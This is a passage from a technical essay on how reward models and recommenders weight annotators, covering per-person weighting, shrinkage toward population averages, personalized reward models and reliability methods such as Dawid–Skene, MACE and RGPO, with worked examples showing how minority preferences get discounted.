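with both rates in percent. When the average is 1.06%, a group that clicks 2.01% of the time gets a weight of 0.78, and one that clicks 0.78% of the time gets 1.07. The weight always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. This reduces the dominance of active users but doesn't come close to making people equal, since someone with a hundred records still counts for far more than someone with two.

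Even this mild change raised the click rate of people who had clicked less than average. In a randomised comparison of two versions that differed only in the weight, their rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%, a relative gain of 9%. The rate for people who had clicked more than average went from 2.01% to 2.03%, a difference small enough to be chance. So low-click users had been getting poorer service partly because other people counted for more, and the developers could fix that part without any visible loss to the others.

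But the gap shrank only slightly, from 1.23 percentage points to 1.18. Stronger weights might have closed more of it, but some people probably click less whatever the assistant suggests. The objection that unequal results are mostly not evidence of unequal influence therefore seems right.

This argument does not apply to a pooled reward model, which estimates nothing about individual users. In the 60/40 example, the system does not learn the tastes of the 40 better in order to serve them individually. It gives everyone the same reply, the one the 40 chose. A defender of pooling would have to argue that the 40 earned that extra influence.

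### Giving each person the same weight

The simplest correction is to divide by volume. If person i made nᵢ comparisons, each of them gets a weight of 1/nᵢ, and the training loss becomes

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ −log σ(r(chosenⱼ) − r(rejectedⱼ)),

where the inner sum runs over that person's comparisons. Everyone's data weight is now 1. In the example, each comparison from the 40 counts 0.1 and each comparison from the 60 counts 0.5. The totals are 40 for A and 60 for B, so B comes out ahead by 0.41. Influence is also almost equal: the gap moves by about 0.042 if any one person reverses all their answers.

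The usual argument against unequal weights is that they waste data. Survey statisticians measure the waste with a formula from Leslie Kish, which gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be just as precise:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each comparison. In the example this is 100²/(400 × 0.1² + 120 × 0.5²) = 10,000/34, or about 294. Weighting people equally thus seems to throw away over 40% of the 520 comparisons and makes the standard error a third larger.

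However, Kish's formula assumes that the answers are independent, and one person's answers are not. Ten comparisons from someone who always prefers A provide much less information about what people want than ten comparisons from ten people. Let ρ be the correlation between any two answers from the same person, and let Wᵢ be that person's total data weight. The effective sample size is then

(ΣWᵢ)² / Σ[Wᵢ² · (1 + (nᵢ − 1)ρ)/nᵢ].

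For the 60/40 example this gives:

| Correlation between one person's answers | Every comparison weighted equally | Every person weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 294 |
| 0.2 | 214 | 212 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 149 |
| 1 | 64 | 100 |

Once the correlation is above about 0.21, weighting people equally gives a more precise estimate than pooling. In the example, people never contradict themselves, so the last row applies, and pooling the 520 comparisons gives only as much information as 64 independent ones. Pooling also estimates the wrong quantity if the aim is to find out what most people want. More comparisons from the same 100 people would only make it more certain that A wins 77% of comparisons.

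Giving each person equal weight can have greater drawbacks in a real reward model. The people who annotate the most may be the only ones who have judged certain prompts, so cutting their weight means learning less about those prompts. Someone who made one careless click also gets as much weight as someone who made a thousand careful comparisons. And developers need to know who made each comparison, which many datasets don't record.

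Results from recommender systems suggest that training on the same number of examples from every user usually lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with training in which users supplied examples in proportion to their activity. Across six combinations of dataset and model, equal numbers made accuracy 11% lower in one case and 7% higher in another, and the difference was about 2% or less in the other four. Equal numbers per user are already standard in LightGCN, a popular recommender.

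Some developers compromise. Liu and colleagues' own method gives each user a total weight that depends on nᵅ, where α = 0 treats people equally and α = 1 treats comparisons equally. It also gives extra weight to unpopular items. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a user's interactions the weight 1/log(an + 1), where the developer chooses a.

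These compromises could greatly reduce the influence of heavy contributors and still leave most people with the reply they don't want. In the 60/40 example, B wins under the first rule only if α is below 0.25. A square-root rule (α = 0.5) still leaves A with 60% of the weight, as does the logarithmic rule with a = 1.

### Weighting toward a representative panel

Dividing by volume gives everyone in the pool equal weight, but it doesn't correct for who joined it. If a third of the public is over 60 but only a tenth of the annotators are, older people's preferences will still count for too little. Sana and colleagues address both problems with sortition, the kind of lottery governments use to select members of citizens' assemblies.

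They started with PRISM's 1,394 raters and set quotas to match the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 people that met the quotas. It maximized the smallest chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on, so that no one from a scarce group had a needlessly low chance.

The researchers used this lottery in two ways. In the first, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons, giving each comparison the weight 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of comparisons that person made. In the second, they kept everyone and gave each comparison the weight πᵢ/nᵢ, where πᵢ is the person's chance of selection. Raters from groups that are scarce in the pool have a high πᵢ and gain weight, while raters from overrepresented groups lose it. The first method's training loss,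 averaged over all possible panels, equals the second's.

Researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative American adults had helped write. Another language model ranked their answers to 3,000 questions. The model trained on the single panel beat the one trained on the full, unweighted pool 61.8% of the time. The model trained on the reweighted pool beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage.

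These results don't show how much the volume correction contributed, because Sana and colleagues never tested it separately from the demographic adjustment. The reweighted version divided by volume and adjusted for demographics, and together these changes made little difference compared with the full-pool version, which had neither.

The single panel's larger advantage is hard to attribute to representation, because reweighting the pool targets the same average objective. The researchers drew only one panel, so its advantage may be due to chance. The panel also supplied only 5,737 comparisons, a tenth of the full set, and the model trained on each about ten times as often. A ready-made subset of 230 raters, also small, came second, ahead of both versions that used all raters. Training the small-data models for fewer steps narrowed the differences but left the ranking unchanged.

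The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers drew from PRISM's international pool to have enough people in every category. A British rater of the right age, religion and education could therefore represent an American who had never taken part. Whether that American benefits depends on how well the seven characteristics predict what a person wants from a chatbot.

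## People with little data are assumed to resemble everyone else

A system that gives everyone equal weight still has to estimate what each person wants. Two or three answers are weak evidence, so when someone has given only that many, shrinkage bases most of the estimate of their preferences on what other people prefer.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose people rate how much better a short reply is than a detailed one, with negative ratings from those who prefer detail. Each of a person's n answers equals her true preference plus random noise with variance σ². If the system relies only on the average of her answers, its expected squared error is σ²/n. If it ignores her answers and guesses the population average, its squared error, averaged over everyone, is τ², the variance between people. If it puts a weight of w on her own average and 1 − w on the population's, the expected squared error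 is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

This is smallest when w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). Writing k for σ²/τ², the ratio of noise variance to variance between people, gives

estimate = n/(n + k) × her own average + k/(n + k) × the population average.

So k is the number of answers at which the two averages count equally. The table uses k = 8 and a population average of +1, a mild preference for short replies. It shows two people who prefer detail, one strongly (−2) and one mildly (−0.5), and assumes that each person's answers average to their true preference.

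| Answers given | Weight on own answers | Estimate for the person at −2 | Estimate for the person at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 56% | −0.67 | +0.17 |
| 16 | 67% | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 86% | −1.59 | −0.29 |

After two answers, the system still estimates that the strong dissenter likes short replies. It needs more than 4 answers from her to get the sign of her preference right, and more than 16 from the mild dissenter. For someone at +1, the estimate is correct before they answer anything.

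The first row describes a new user. Before a user's first choice, the estimate of their preferences comes entirely from the prior, which is what the system assumes about people before it has any answers from them (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026, *Agentic-Priors*).

The value of k also depends on other people. If their preferences become more alike, τ² falls and k rises. Halving τ² would double the number of answers the mild dissenter needs, to more than 32, even though nothing about her has changed.

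Few systems apply this formula directly. Most add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the square of the distance between a person's estimated preferences and the average, as in matrix factorization. For numerical ratings, the right penalty gives exactly the formula above. For comparisons, the penalty has a similar effect.

### Adding up the estimates

If everyone has given the same number of answers, shrinkage leaves the total unchanged. Every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, so the upward and downward moves cancel. The total becomes inaccurate when dissenters have less data than other people.

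Suppose 80 people at +1 have answered so many questions that shrinkage barely moves their estimates, while 20 people at −5 have answered two questions each. The true total is 80 − 100 = −20, so detailed replies are better overall, and the population average is −0.2. With k = 8, the estimate for each of the 20 is

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −1.16.

The total is now 80 − 23.2, or about +57, and the system chooses short replies.

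This calculation assumes the system knows the true population average, which is generous. If the system instead pools all the answers to calculate the average, the 80 dominate and the average is near +1. The estimate for each of the 20 is then −0.2, and the total is +76.

Although all 100 people have the same weight in the average, the 20 have less influence on the total. If the average answer of one of the 20 rose by 1, the total would rise by only 0.36, with 0.20 coming through her own estimate and 0.16 through the population average, which the system uses to fill in the estimates of all 20. The same change by one of the 80 would raise the total by 1.16. The developer could have got the same result by counting each of the 20 less than a third as much as each of the others. Each of the 20 would need to answer 31 questions for the total to have the right sign.

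None of this happens if people with little data have the same mix of preferences as everyone else. A developer can't assume they do, because light and heavy Last.fm listeners differ in age.

### Why statisticians shrink anyway

People use shrinkage because it makes estimates more accurate, often by a lot. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator that always has a lower expected total squared error than the separate sample averages when there are three or more unknown averages to estimate. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested it by predicting 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages over their first 45 times at bat.

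The estimator put a weight of 0.209 on each player's own record and 0.791 on the average of all 18, which corresponds to a k of about 170. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whose earlier seasons had already shown him to be an exceptional hitter. He started the season batting .400, and the estimator lowered that to .290, close to an ordinary player's average. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was slightly less accurate than his early average. Efron and Morris had described the general problem in 1971. The usual Bayesian estimate shrinks toward a prior average, so it has a high expected error for someone whose true value is far from that average.

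The formula shows how far is too far. Shrinkage raises a person's expected squared error if her true preference is more than

√(2 + k/n)

standard deviations from the population average. With k = 8 and two answers, the cut-off is 2.45 standard deviations. If preferences follow a normal distribution, only about 1.4% of people are further out than that. With ten answers the cut-off is 1.67, and about 9% are. So shrinkage makes the estimate more accurate for nearly everyone with little data, including most people with somewhat unusual preferences.

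But better estimates of individuals can still produce a worse decision about the group. In the example above, the 20 dissenters are only 2 standard deviations from the average, so shrinkage lowers the expected error for every one of them. It still reverses the sign of the total, because their remaining errors are all in the same direction and add up. The total would be noisy without shrinkage but would have the right sign about 82% of the time, whereas with shrinkage it would almost always have the wrong one. Greater accuracy for individuals is therefore not enough to justify using the shrunken estimates to choose one reply for everyone.

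#### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris's fix, the "limited translation" estimator, shrinks estimates as usual but caps how far each can move from the person's own average. In the baseball data, one version set the cap at 0.68 standard errors, while full shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56. The cap gave him an estimate of .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. In theory, this version keeps 80% of the gain from shrinkage. It also cuts the largest expected squared error any one player can face from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected squared error of his own average.

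The cap can also worsen predictions for people who only appear unusual in a small sample. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 times at bat and .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicted .244 for him, but the cap held the prediction down to .218. He had only had a bad start, but 45 times at bat were too few to distinguish that from a lack of ability.

The cap would help the strong dissenter in the table. If τ is 1, her average after two answers has a standard error of 2, so a cap of 0.68 standard errors lets her estimate move only from −2 to −0.64, which has the right sign. But the cap would not help the mild dissenter with two answers. Shrinkage moves her estimate by only 0.6 standard errors, which is below the cap, so her estimate stays at +0.70.

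#### Unequal data changes the ranking

Shrinkage moves estimates closer together without changing their order when everyone has the same amount of data, but it can also change their order when the amounts differ. Efron and Morris also estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador, using samples of different sizes. The city with the highest observed rate had 29% more cases than expected for its residents' ages. Because this figure was very uncertain, shrinkage reduced it to 3.5%, and the city dropped from first to twelfth. The second-ranked city had much more reliable data, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19%, and it moved to first.

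A system that ranks replies by shrunken ratings will pull a reply's rating toward the average when only a few thinly observed people have rated it, even if all of them loved it.

### Personalized reward models

A personalized reward model scores each response separately for each user. Most such models also use other users' data, because few people supply enough comparisons to train a model from their data alone.

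Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. One dataset has eight simulated users, each an existing reward model with its own preferences. One user's choices matched the majority vote only 33% of the time. A model trained on all users' pooled comparisons failed to capture this user's minority preferences, while a model trained only on the user's own comparisons preserved them.

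The method with the best average accuracy trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting a choice given the user's identity and one for predicting it without. The second loss pulls predictions for every user toward the shared model. Average accuracy was up to 6% better than with separate models, but accuracy suffered somewhat for the user least like the others, much as in the baseball data. However, the simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes separate models look better than they would with real people.

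Dong and colleagues also tested new users who had supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Giving each new user the model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model. Group preference optimization, a method that learns from many users how to predict a person's choices from a few examples, was almost as accurate as separate models trained on the full data. New users can therefore lose much less accuracy with one method than another, at least when they are as consistent as these simulated users.

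Besides accuracy, another reason to keep users close to a shared model is to preserve its performance on safety and reasoning. In one study, fine-tuning a safety-trained reward model on individual users' preferences lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

#### Building each person from shared parts

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much a system has to learn about each person. It learns a small set of reward functions from existing users. A new user's reward is a weighted average of these functions, so the system only has to learn the weights, which takes a handful of comparisons. The training loss also gives each existing user's data the same weight.

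The method may still fail to fit an atypical user. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so every user's reward is always a weighted average of the shared functions. If none of those functions rewards what a person wants, collecting more data from her won't help.

The results Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM are wrong because of a formatting bug. They reported that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices from about four examples each, compared with 61% for a pooled model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's published code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy in their test fell from about 98% to 59%, no better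 than the reward model LoRe had started from. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their results.

Eldagla and colleagues then built a method that makes the shrinkage explicit. Each user's weights are the sum of a population term, which everyone shares, and a personal deviation:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ.

Training penalises the square of the reward that each user's deviation δᵤ adds. The penalty is equally strong for every user, but the influence of a user's data grows with the number of comparisons, so deviations stay close to zero for people with little data. The weights can be negative, so what raises the reward for one user can lower it for another. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training shows how much the personal part contributes.

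They tested this on PRISM, where the median user had 15 comparisons for testing, and on 200 users from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal part had no measurable effect. On Community Alignment, removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Dropping the penalty altogether made no difference, so the result was not due to the penalty being too strong. Looking only at users with at least 200 comparisons made no difference either.

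Learning from new users' own comparisons showed no sign of improving predictions. The population term alone correctly predicted 66.6% of the choices of 60 people who were not in its training data. Accuracy was 65.4% after learning from five of a person's own comparisons and 66.1% after learning from 50. The drop at five comparisons is small enough to be chance.

The method might have found no differences because it couldn't detect them, so the team tested it on planted preferences. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted only 52%. When the team planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user. The method would probably have detected differences that strong and consistent if many real users had them, but it could have missed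 weaker ones or ones that the underlying model doesn't represent well.

This supports shrinkage, as do Dong and colleagues' results on human data. On a summarisation dataset where each of five annotators agreed with the majority vote over 80% of the time, seven of the eight methods performed about equally well. For most people in these datasets, the population average may be the best guess a developer can make.

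But averages over users can hide a small minority, possibly the users whom shrinkage harms. If 1% of users would gain ten percentage points from a personal estimate, average accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points, too little for Eldagla and colleagues to distinguish from chance.

### Unusual taste in recommender systems

Recommender systems offer more direct evidence about unusual people, because their records show what each person chose. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) studied 3,000 users from each of Last.fm, MovieLens and MyAnimeList, a site for rating Japanese animation. He divided each set of users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular items, then tested two recommenders.

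In all six combinations of dataset and recommender, predictions were least accurate for the group least interested in popular items, though the gaps were mostly modest. With matrix factorization, the average error on MovieLens's five-point scale was 0.75 for this group and 0.70 for the most mainstream one. On Last.fm, whose scale runs to 1,000, it was 42 for the least mainstream listeners, 41 for the most mainstream, and 34 for those in between.

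The recommendations differed more. Kowald measured "popularity lift", the percentage by which recommended items are more popular, on average, than the items a user had already chosen. With matrix factorization, it was 57% for the least mainstream MovieLens users and 22% for the most mainstream. On MyAnimeList the figures were 87% and 13%. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, since it moves people more when they are further from the average. Some of the gap is also arithmetic, because a recommendation list can easily be more popular than a profile of obscure items.

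Last.fm was the exception, with a lift of 10% for the least mainstream listeners and 33% for the most mainstream. Kowald thinks the measure is misleading for music because it counts each artist once, even if someone has played them hundreds of times. Kowald's *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) also reports that recommenders amplified popularity bias more for women than for men.

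Lack of personal data probably doesn't explain these results. The MovieLens users had rated 225 films on average, and niche users elsewhere were about as likely as others to be heavy users. But estimates for items shrink too. The average artist in the Last.fm data had only 11 listeners, and the penalty in matrix factorization pulls the numbers for a rarely chosen artist toward zero. Someone who loves obscure music can supply plenty of data and still get poor recommendations, because few others have supplied data on the same artists.

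#### Privacy noise

Differential privacy is a way to stop anyone from working out a person's data from a system's output. It requires that, for any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ,

where M is the training method, D and D′ differ only in one person's data, as they do in the definition of influence, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and also a tighter limit on each person's influence. Developers usually meet this limit by adding noise.

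The same privacy limit harms some users more than others. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, added privacy noise to four recommenders trained on film ratings and business reviews. A neural recommender lost less than 10% of its accuracy at ε of about 1 with noise added during training. Two matrix factorization methods lost more, especially for users with niche tastes. The fourth, which compresses each user's history into a few numbers and reconstructs it, became much less accurate for sparsely represented groups.

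The shrinkage formula suggests one reason. If the system adds enough noise to double each answer's variance, k rises from 8 to 16. The person at −2 then needs more than 8 answers, instead of more than 4, before their estimate falls on the right side of zero. People near the average lose much less, because the population average already described them well.

### Shrinking toward a better guess

The population average is a poor guess for people who belong to a distinct group. If the system could identify the 20 people in the group, it could shrink their estimates toward the group's average of −5 instead of the population's −0.2. Each of their estimates would then be −5, and the population total would be −20 again. Even with two answers per person, the group has 40 answers, enough for a rough estimate of its average.

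Estimating a person's preferences partly from her group's depends on having the right groups. Bose and colleagues object in the LoRe paper that predefined categories such as demographics can overlook differences within each group. A person who disagrees with her group would be worse off if the system moved its estimate of her preferences toward the group's.

A mixture prior does not need labels. The system assumes that people come in a few types, learns the types from existing users, and uses each person's answers to estimate the probability that she belongs to each. In the example, it would start with an 80% chance that a new person is at +1 and a 20% chance that she is at −5. Assuming normally distributed noise, it hardly helps when the 20 have given two answers each, because the total is still about +54 on average. But the total has the right sign once they have given 13 answers each,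 compared with 31 for ordinary shrinkage. A mixture prior does not help a user who fits none of the types.

Arcanjo and colleagues get the initial guess from a language model instead. They ask it how a person would trade off, for example, travel time against cost, and convert the reply into a prior that the system updates as the person makes choices. Across seven datasets, this improved predictions for new users by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformative prior. By one measure, it helped about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people. On most datasets, the prior was almost as good when the model had no information about the individual. The benefit therefore comes mainly from information about what people in general want, which offers little protection to someone who wants something else.

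### Asking more questions

The uncertainty that makes a system discount a person's answers is also a reason to ask her for more. After n answers, the expected squared error is τ²k/(n + k). With k = 8, a third answer from someone who has given two reduces this error by 0.073τ², over 100 times the 0.0007τ² reduction from one more answer by someone who has given 100. A developer who can ask only a fixed number of questions should therefore direct many of them to thinly observed people, although pools in which anyone can answer as often as they like tend to collect more answers from people who have already given many.

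In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called CAPE that uses other users' preferences to guess a new user's. It first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks the new user the question whose answer is most uncertain, or the one likely to reveal most about their other preferences. After each answer, it updates all its guesses and chooses the next question.

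In one example, CAPE asked two users whether they wanted a conversational tone. Based on their answers, it next asked the first, who strongly did, about humour and the second, who strongly did not, about formal definitions. After five questions, it had found all three of each user's preferences. A rival system trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

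The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. On their scale, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100. Replies that assumed each user was average scored 72 to 82 without asking the user anything. CAPE scored 77 to 87 after asking each user five questions, 4 to 6 points higher on each test. Most of its advantage came from knowing which preferences go together. Choosing the questions cleverly rather than at random saved only about one question per user.

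All these users were simulated. Real people may give inconsistent answers or lose patience, and bad questions can make replies worse. The CAPE paper cites an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to ask users about their preferences led to replies that fitted the user less well than a generic reply.

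## Reliability scores that measure agreement with the majority

Asking someone more questions gives her more influence only if the system trusts her answers. Developers have no correct answers to check preferences against, so they usually judge an annotator's reliability by comparing her answers with other people's. The resulting score falls whenever she disagrees with the majority, whether she is careless or wants something different.

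### How Dawid–Skene works

Most of these methods descend from a procedure that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for estimating how often observers make mistakes. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody can see, and that annotators report it with some errors. Anyone who knew the true labels could count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable labels. Developers know neither, so the procedure estimates each from the other:

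1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often she gave the label now assumed to be true.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

When there are two equally common labels, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of

log(p/(1 − p))

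in step 3, and the label with the larger total wins. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, someone who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and someone who flips a coin has zero. If the question has a factual answer and people err independently, no other weighting does better, a result related to the jury theorem.

### What happens to a sincere dissenter

Suppose five annotators judge the same 100 pairs of replies. In 50 pairs, one reply contains an obvious mistake, and all five annotators choose the other. In the remaining 50, one reply is short and the other is detailed. Four annotators always choose the short reply, and the fifth always chooses the detailed one. All five answer sincerely and without misclicks.

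The majority vote in step 1 makes the short reply the "true" answer to all 50 length questions. The other four then match the inferred truth every time, while the fifth matches it half the time. Her weight is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, the same as for someone who answered by flipping a coin. Her answers on the pairs with mistakes also get no weight, although she got every one of them right.

A perfect score would give the other four infinite weight, so suppose the software caps p at 0.95. For a question about length, the software then calculates odds of 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, that the short reply is the true answer. A reward model trained on the inferred labels therefore gets no evidence that anyone wanted detail.

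In a large pool, repeating the steps reduces the minority's weight further. Suppose 20% of the pool want detail, and five people drawn at random judge each pair. When all judgments are pooled, the detailed reply wins 20% of the comparisons on length. Under a majority vote, it wins only about 6% of the length pairs, those where people who want detail happen to outnumber the others among the five judges. Because they sometimes win, people who want detail match the inferred truth 59% of the time after the first round. Each then gets a weight of only 0.36, compared with 4.3 for everyone else, so one person who prefers short replies now outvotes four of them. In the next round, their match rate falls to almost exactly 50% and their weight to about zero.

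The procedure favors the majority because it assumes that annotators make errors independently. If the fifth annotator in the small panel were always right, the other four would all have to be wrong on the same 50 pairs. That is very unlikely if their errors are independent, but four people with the same taste would be expected to give the same answers. The assumption can also fail on factual questions. If four lay annotators miss a legal error that only the fifth has the training to spot, the procedure lowers her weight even though she is right.

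If the panel splits over length on every pair, the dissenter never matches the inferred truth. With p limited to at least 0.05, her weight is −2.94, so her vote for a detailed reply counts as evidence for the short one. The answers would fit the model equally well if she were always right and the other four always wrong, and only starting from a majority vote rules that out.

### MACE and CrowdTruth

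MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a 2013 method, replaces general error rates with a model of spam. It assumes that an annotator either reports the true label or spams (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Quality and Variation*). A spammer answers from personal habit, such as always clicking "no", regardless of the item. An annotator's competence, θ, is the probability that she is not spamming.

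With two labels in random order, a spammer matches the majority half the time by luck, so an annotator's match rate is θ + (1 − θ)/2. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority on 20% of pairs matches it 80% of the time, so θ is 0.6. MACE therefore attributes 40% of their answers to spam: the 20% that differ from the majority's and another 20% that it counts as lucky guesses. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of disagreement, ignoring any prior assumptions about competence.

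| Pairs on which she dissents | Dawid–Skene weight of her vote | MACE weight of her vote | Answers MACE attributes to spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 20% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | −1.39 | 0 | 100% |

Dawid–Skene and MACE differ only for people who disagree with the majority more often than they agree. Dawid–Skene reverses their votes, while MACE treats them as spammers and ignores them. Neither method can distinguish someone who sincerely dissents on 20% of pairs from someone who shares the majority's taste and misclicks on 20%.

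CrowdTruth, another popular method, makes some allowance for disagreement by giving less weight to items on which people disagree. It scores each annotator by multiplying her agreement with the other annotators by her agreement with the combined label. In the five-person example, the dissenter's score would be 0.25 without this allowance. With it, a rough first pass gives her about 0.39 and the others 0.89. But the method also gives low-scoring annotators less weight when it measures an item's ambiguity. Her low score therefore makes the length questions look less ambiguous, and on the second pass her own score falls to about 0.32. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, also filters raters by how well their past ratings matched the outcome.

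### Reliability scores in language model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model preference datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses Dawid–Skene to infer whether one response is truly better or the two are tied, drops the ties, and trains on the rest with a weighted version of DPO.

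RGPO estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true answer. Her reliability score is the average of the entries for correct answers. This average discards useful information. With two labels, someone who always clicks the left-hand reply scores 0.5, and so does someone who sincerely dissents on half the pairs. Their full tables differ because only the first person's answers favour one side of the screen.

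The scores then determine how strongly the model learns from each pair. RGPO adds up the scores of the annotators on each side, which gives one side a share P of the total, and calculates

s = 1 − H, where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

H is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equal. Training multiplies the pair's loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is 1 by default. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an even split gets 0.50. A 4-to-1 split gets 0.64 if all five annotators have the same score. But if the dissenter scores 0.5 and the others score 0.95, the pair looks less contested and its weight rises to 0.72, so the model learns the majority's answer more strongly.

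#### Is the true preference only a summary?

RGPO assumes that each pair has a "latent true preference" that reflects a real difference in quality. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting judgements, and say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on people.

This reply supports the inferred label but undermines the reliability score. The average height of the people in a room is a useful summary, but a very tall person can still report her own height reliably. Similarly, if the latent preference only summarises what people want, being far from it isn't evidence of error or a reason to trust someone less.

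They also argue that the scores allow for difficulty, so annotators who judge many ambiguous pairs are not unfairly penalised. This holds when the votes are nearly even, because the inferred truth is then uncertain and either answer earns partial credit. But in a 4-to-1 split, the procedure quickly becomes almost certain, and the dissenter gets almost no credit.

#### What RGPO changed

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has four judgements on each pair, and on 11,824 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset. When all annotators were treated equally, 12% of pairs in each dataset were labelled as ties. RGPO raised this to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Since training leaves out ties, nobody's answers on those pairs have any data weight. This is not always bad for a minority. If RGPO dropped all the pairs that compare short and detailed replies, the model would learn nothing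 about length, and people who want detail might prefer that to a model that learns to favour short replies.

Some evenly split pairs stay in the data with one response labeled the winner. Two MultiPref annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred another, yet RGPO inferred that the first list was better. Because the votes were tied, the result depended on the annotators' estimated error rates and on how often the response in each position won across the dataset.

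The resulting models usually did better on standard benchmarks. For a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene step, since the model reached 37.5% without the entropy weight. But AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and reports a single win rate, so it can't show whether dissenters got worse replies.

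It is also unclear whether the gain came from identifying reliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgement, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The DPO gain was about the same, from 28.8% to 31.8%, even though these "annotators" were not individual people. The researchers point out that the scores differ systematically by position in the list. Another possible explanation is that leaving out contested pairs helps, whoever judged them. The researchers also compared RGPO with a filter that removed only the 4% of judgements that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, and RGPO did better. But RGPO left out far more data, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

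The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. Someone who agrees with the inferred truth 80% of the time still has about a 10% chance of matching it at most once in her first three comparisons, so low-activity users can get very low scores by bad luck. Here, shrinking their scores towards the average would protect them.

#### Learning the opposite of what someone chose

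Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, developed a method that also compares annotators with the language model during training. If the model currently gives an annotator's choice a probability of m, and her reliability is η, the estimated probability w that her choice is correct satisfies

log(w/(1 − w)) = log(m/(1 − m)) + log(η/(1 − η)).

The Dawid–Skene weight, w, is the probability that the reply a user chose is the better one, given the model's prediction and her reliability. Training moves the model's prediction towards w, and her reliability becomes the average of w over her comparisons. Suppose a user chooses the detailed reply when the model gives it a 20% chance of being better. If her reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the model moves towards her choice. At 0.5, w is 0.20 and her choice doesn't change the prediction. At 0.3, w is 0.10, so her choice makes the model favour the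 detailed reply less.

On MultiPref, this method raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and gave low reliability scores to a sizeable minority of the annotators. Cao and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers true reliability, but they defined true reliability as agreement with GPT-4o's labels and created less reliable annotators by adding errors to the data. The test couldn't show how the method treats sincere dissenters because it didn't include any.

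### Who disagrees with majority labels

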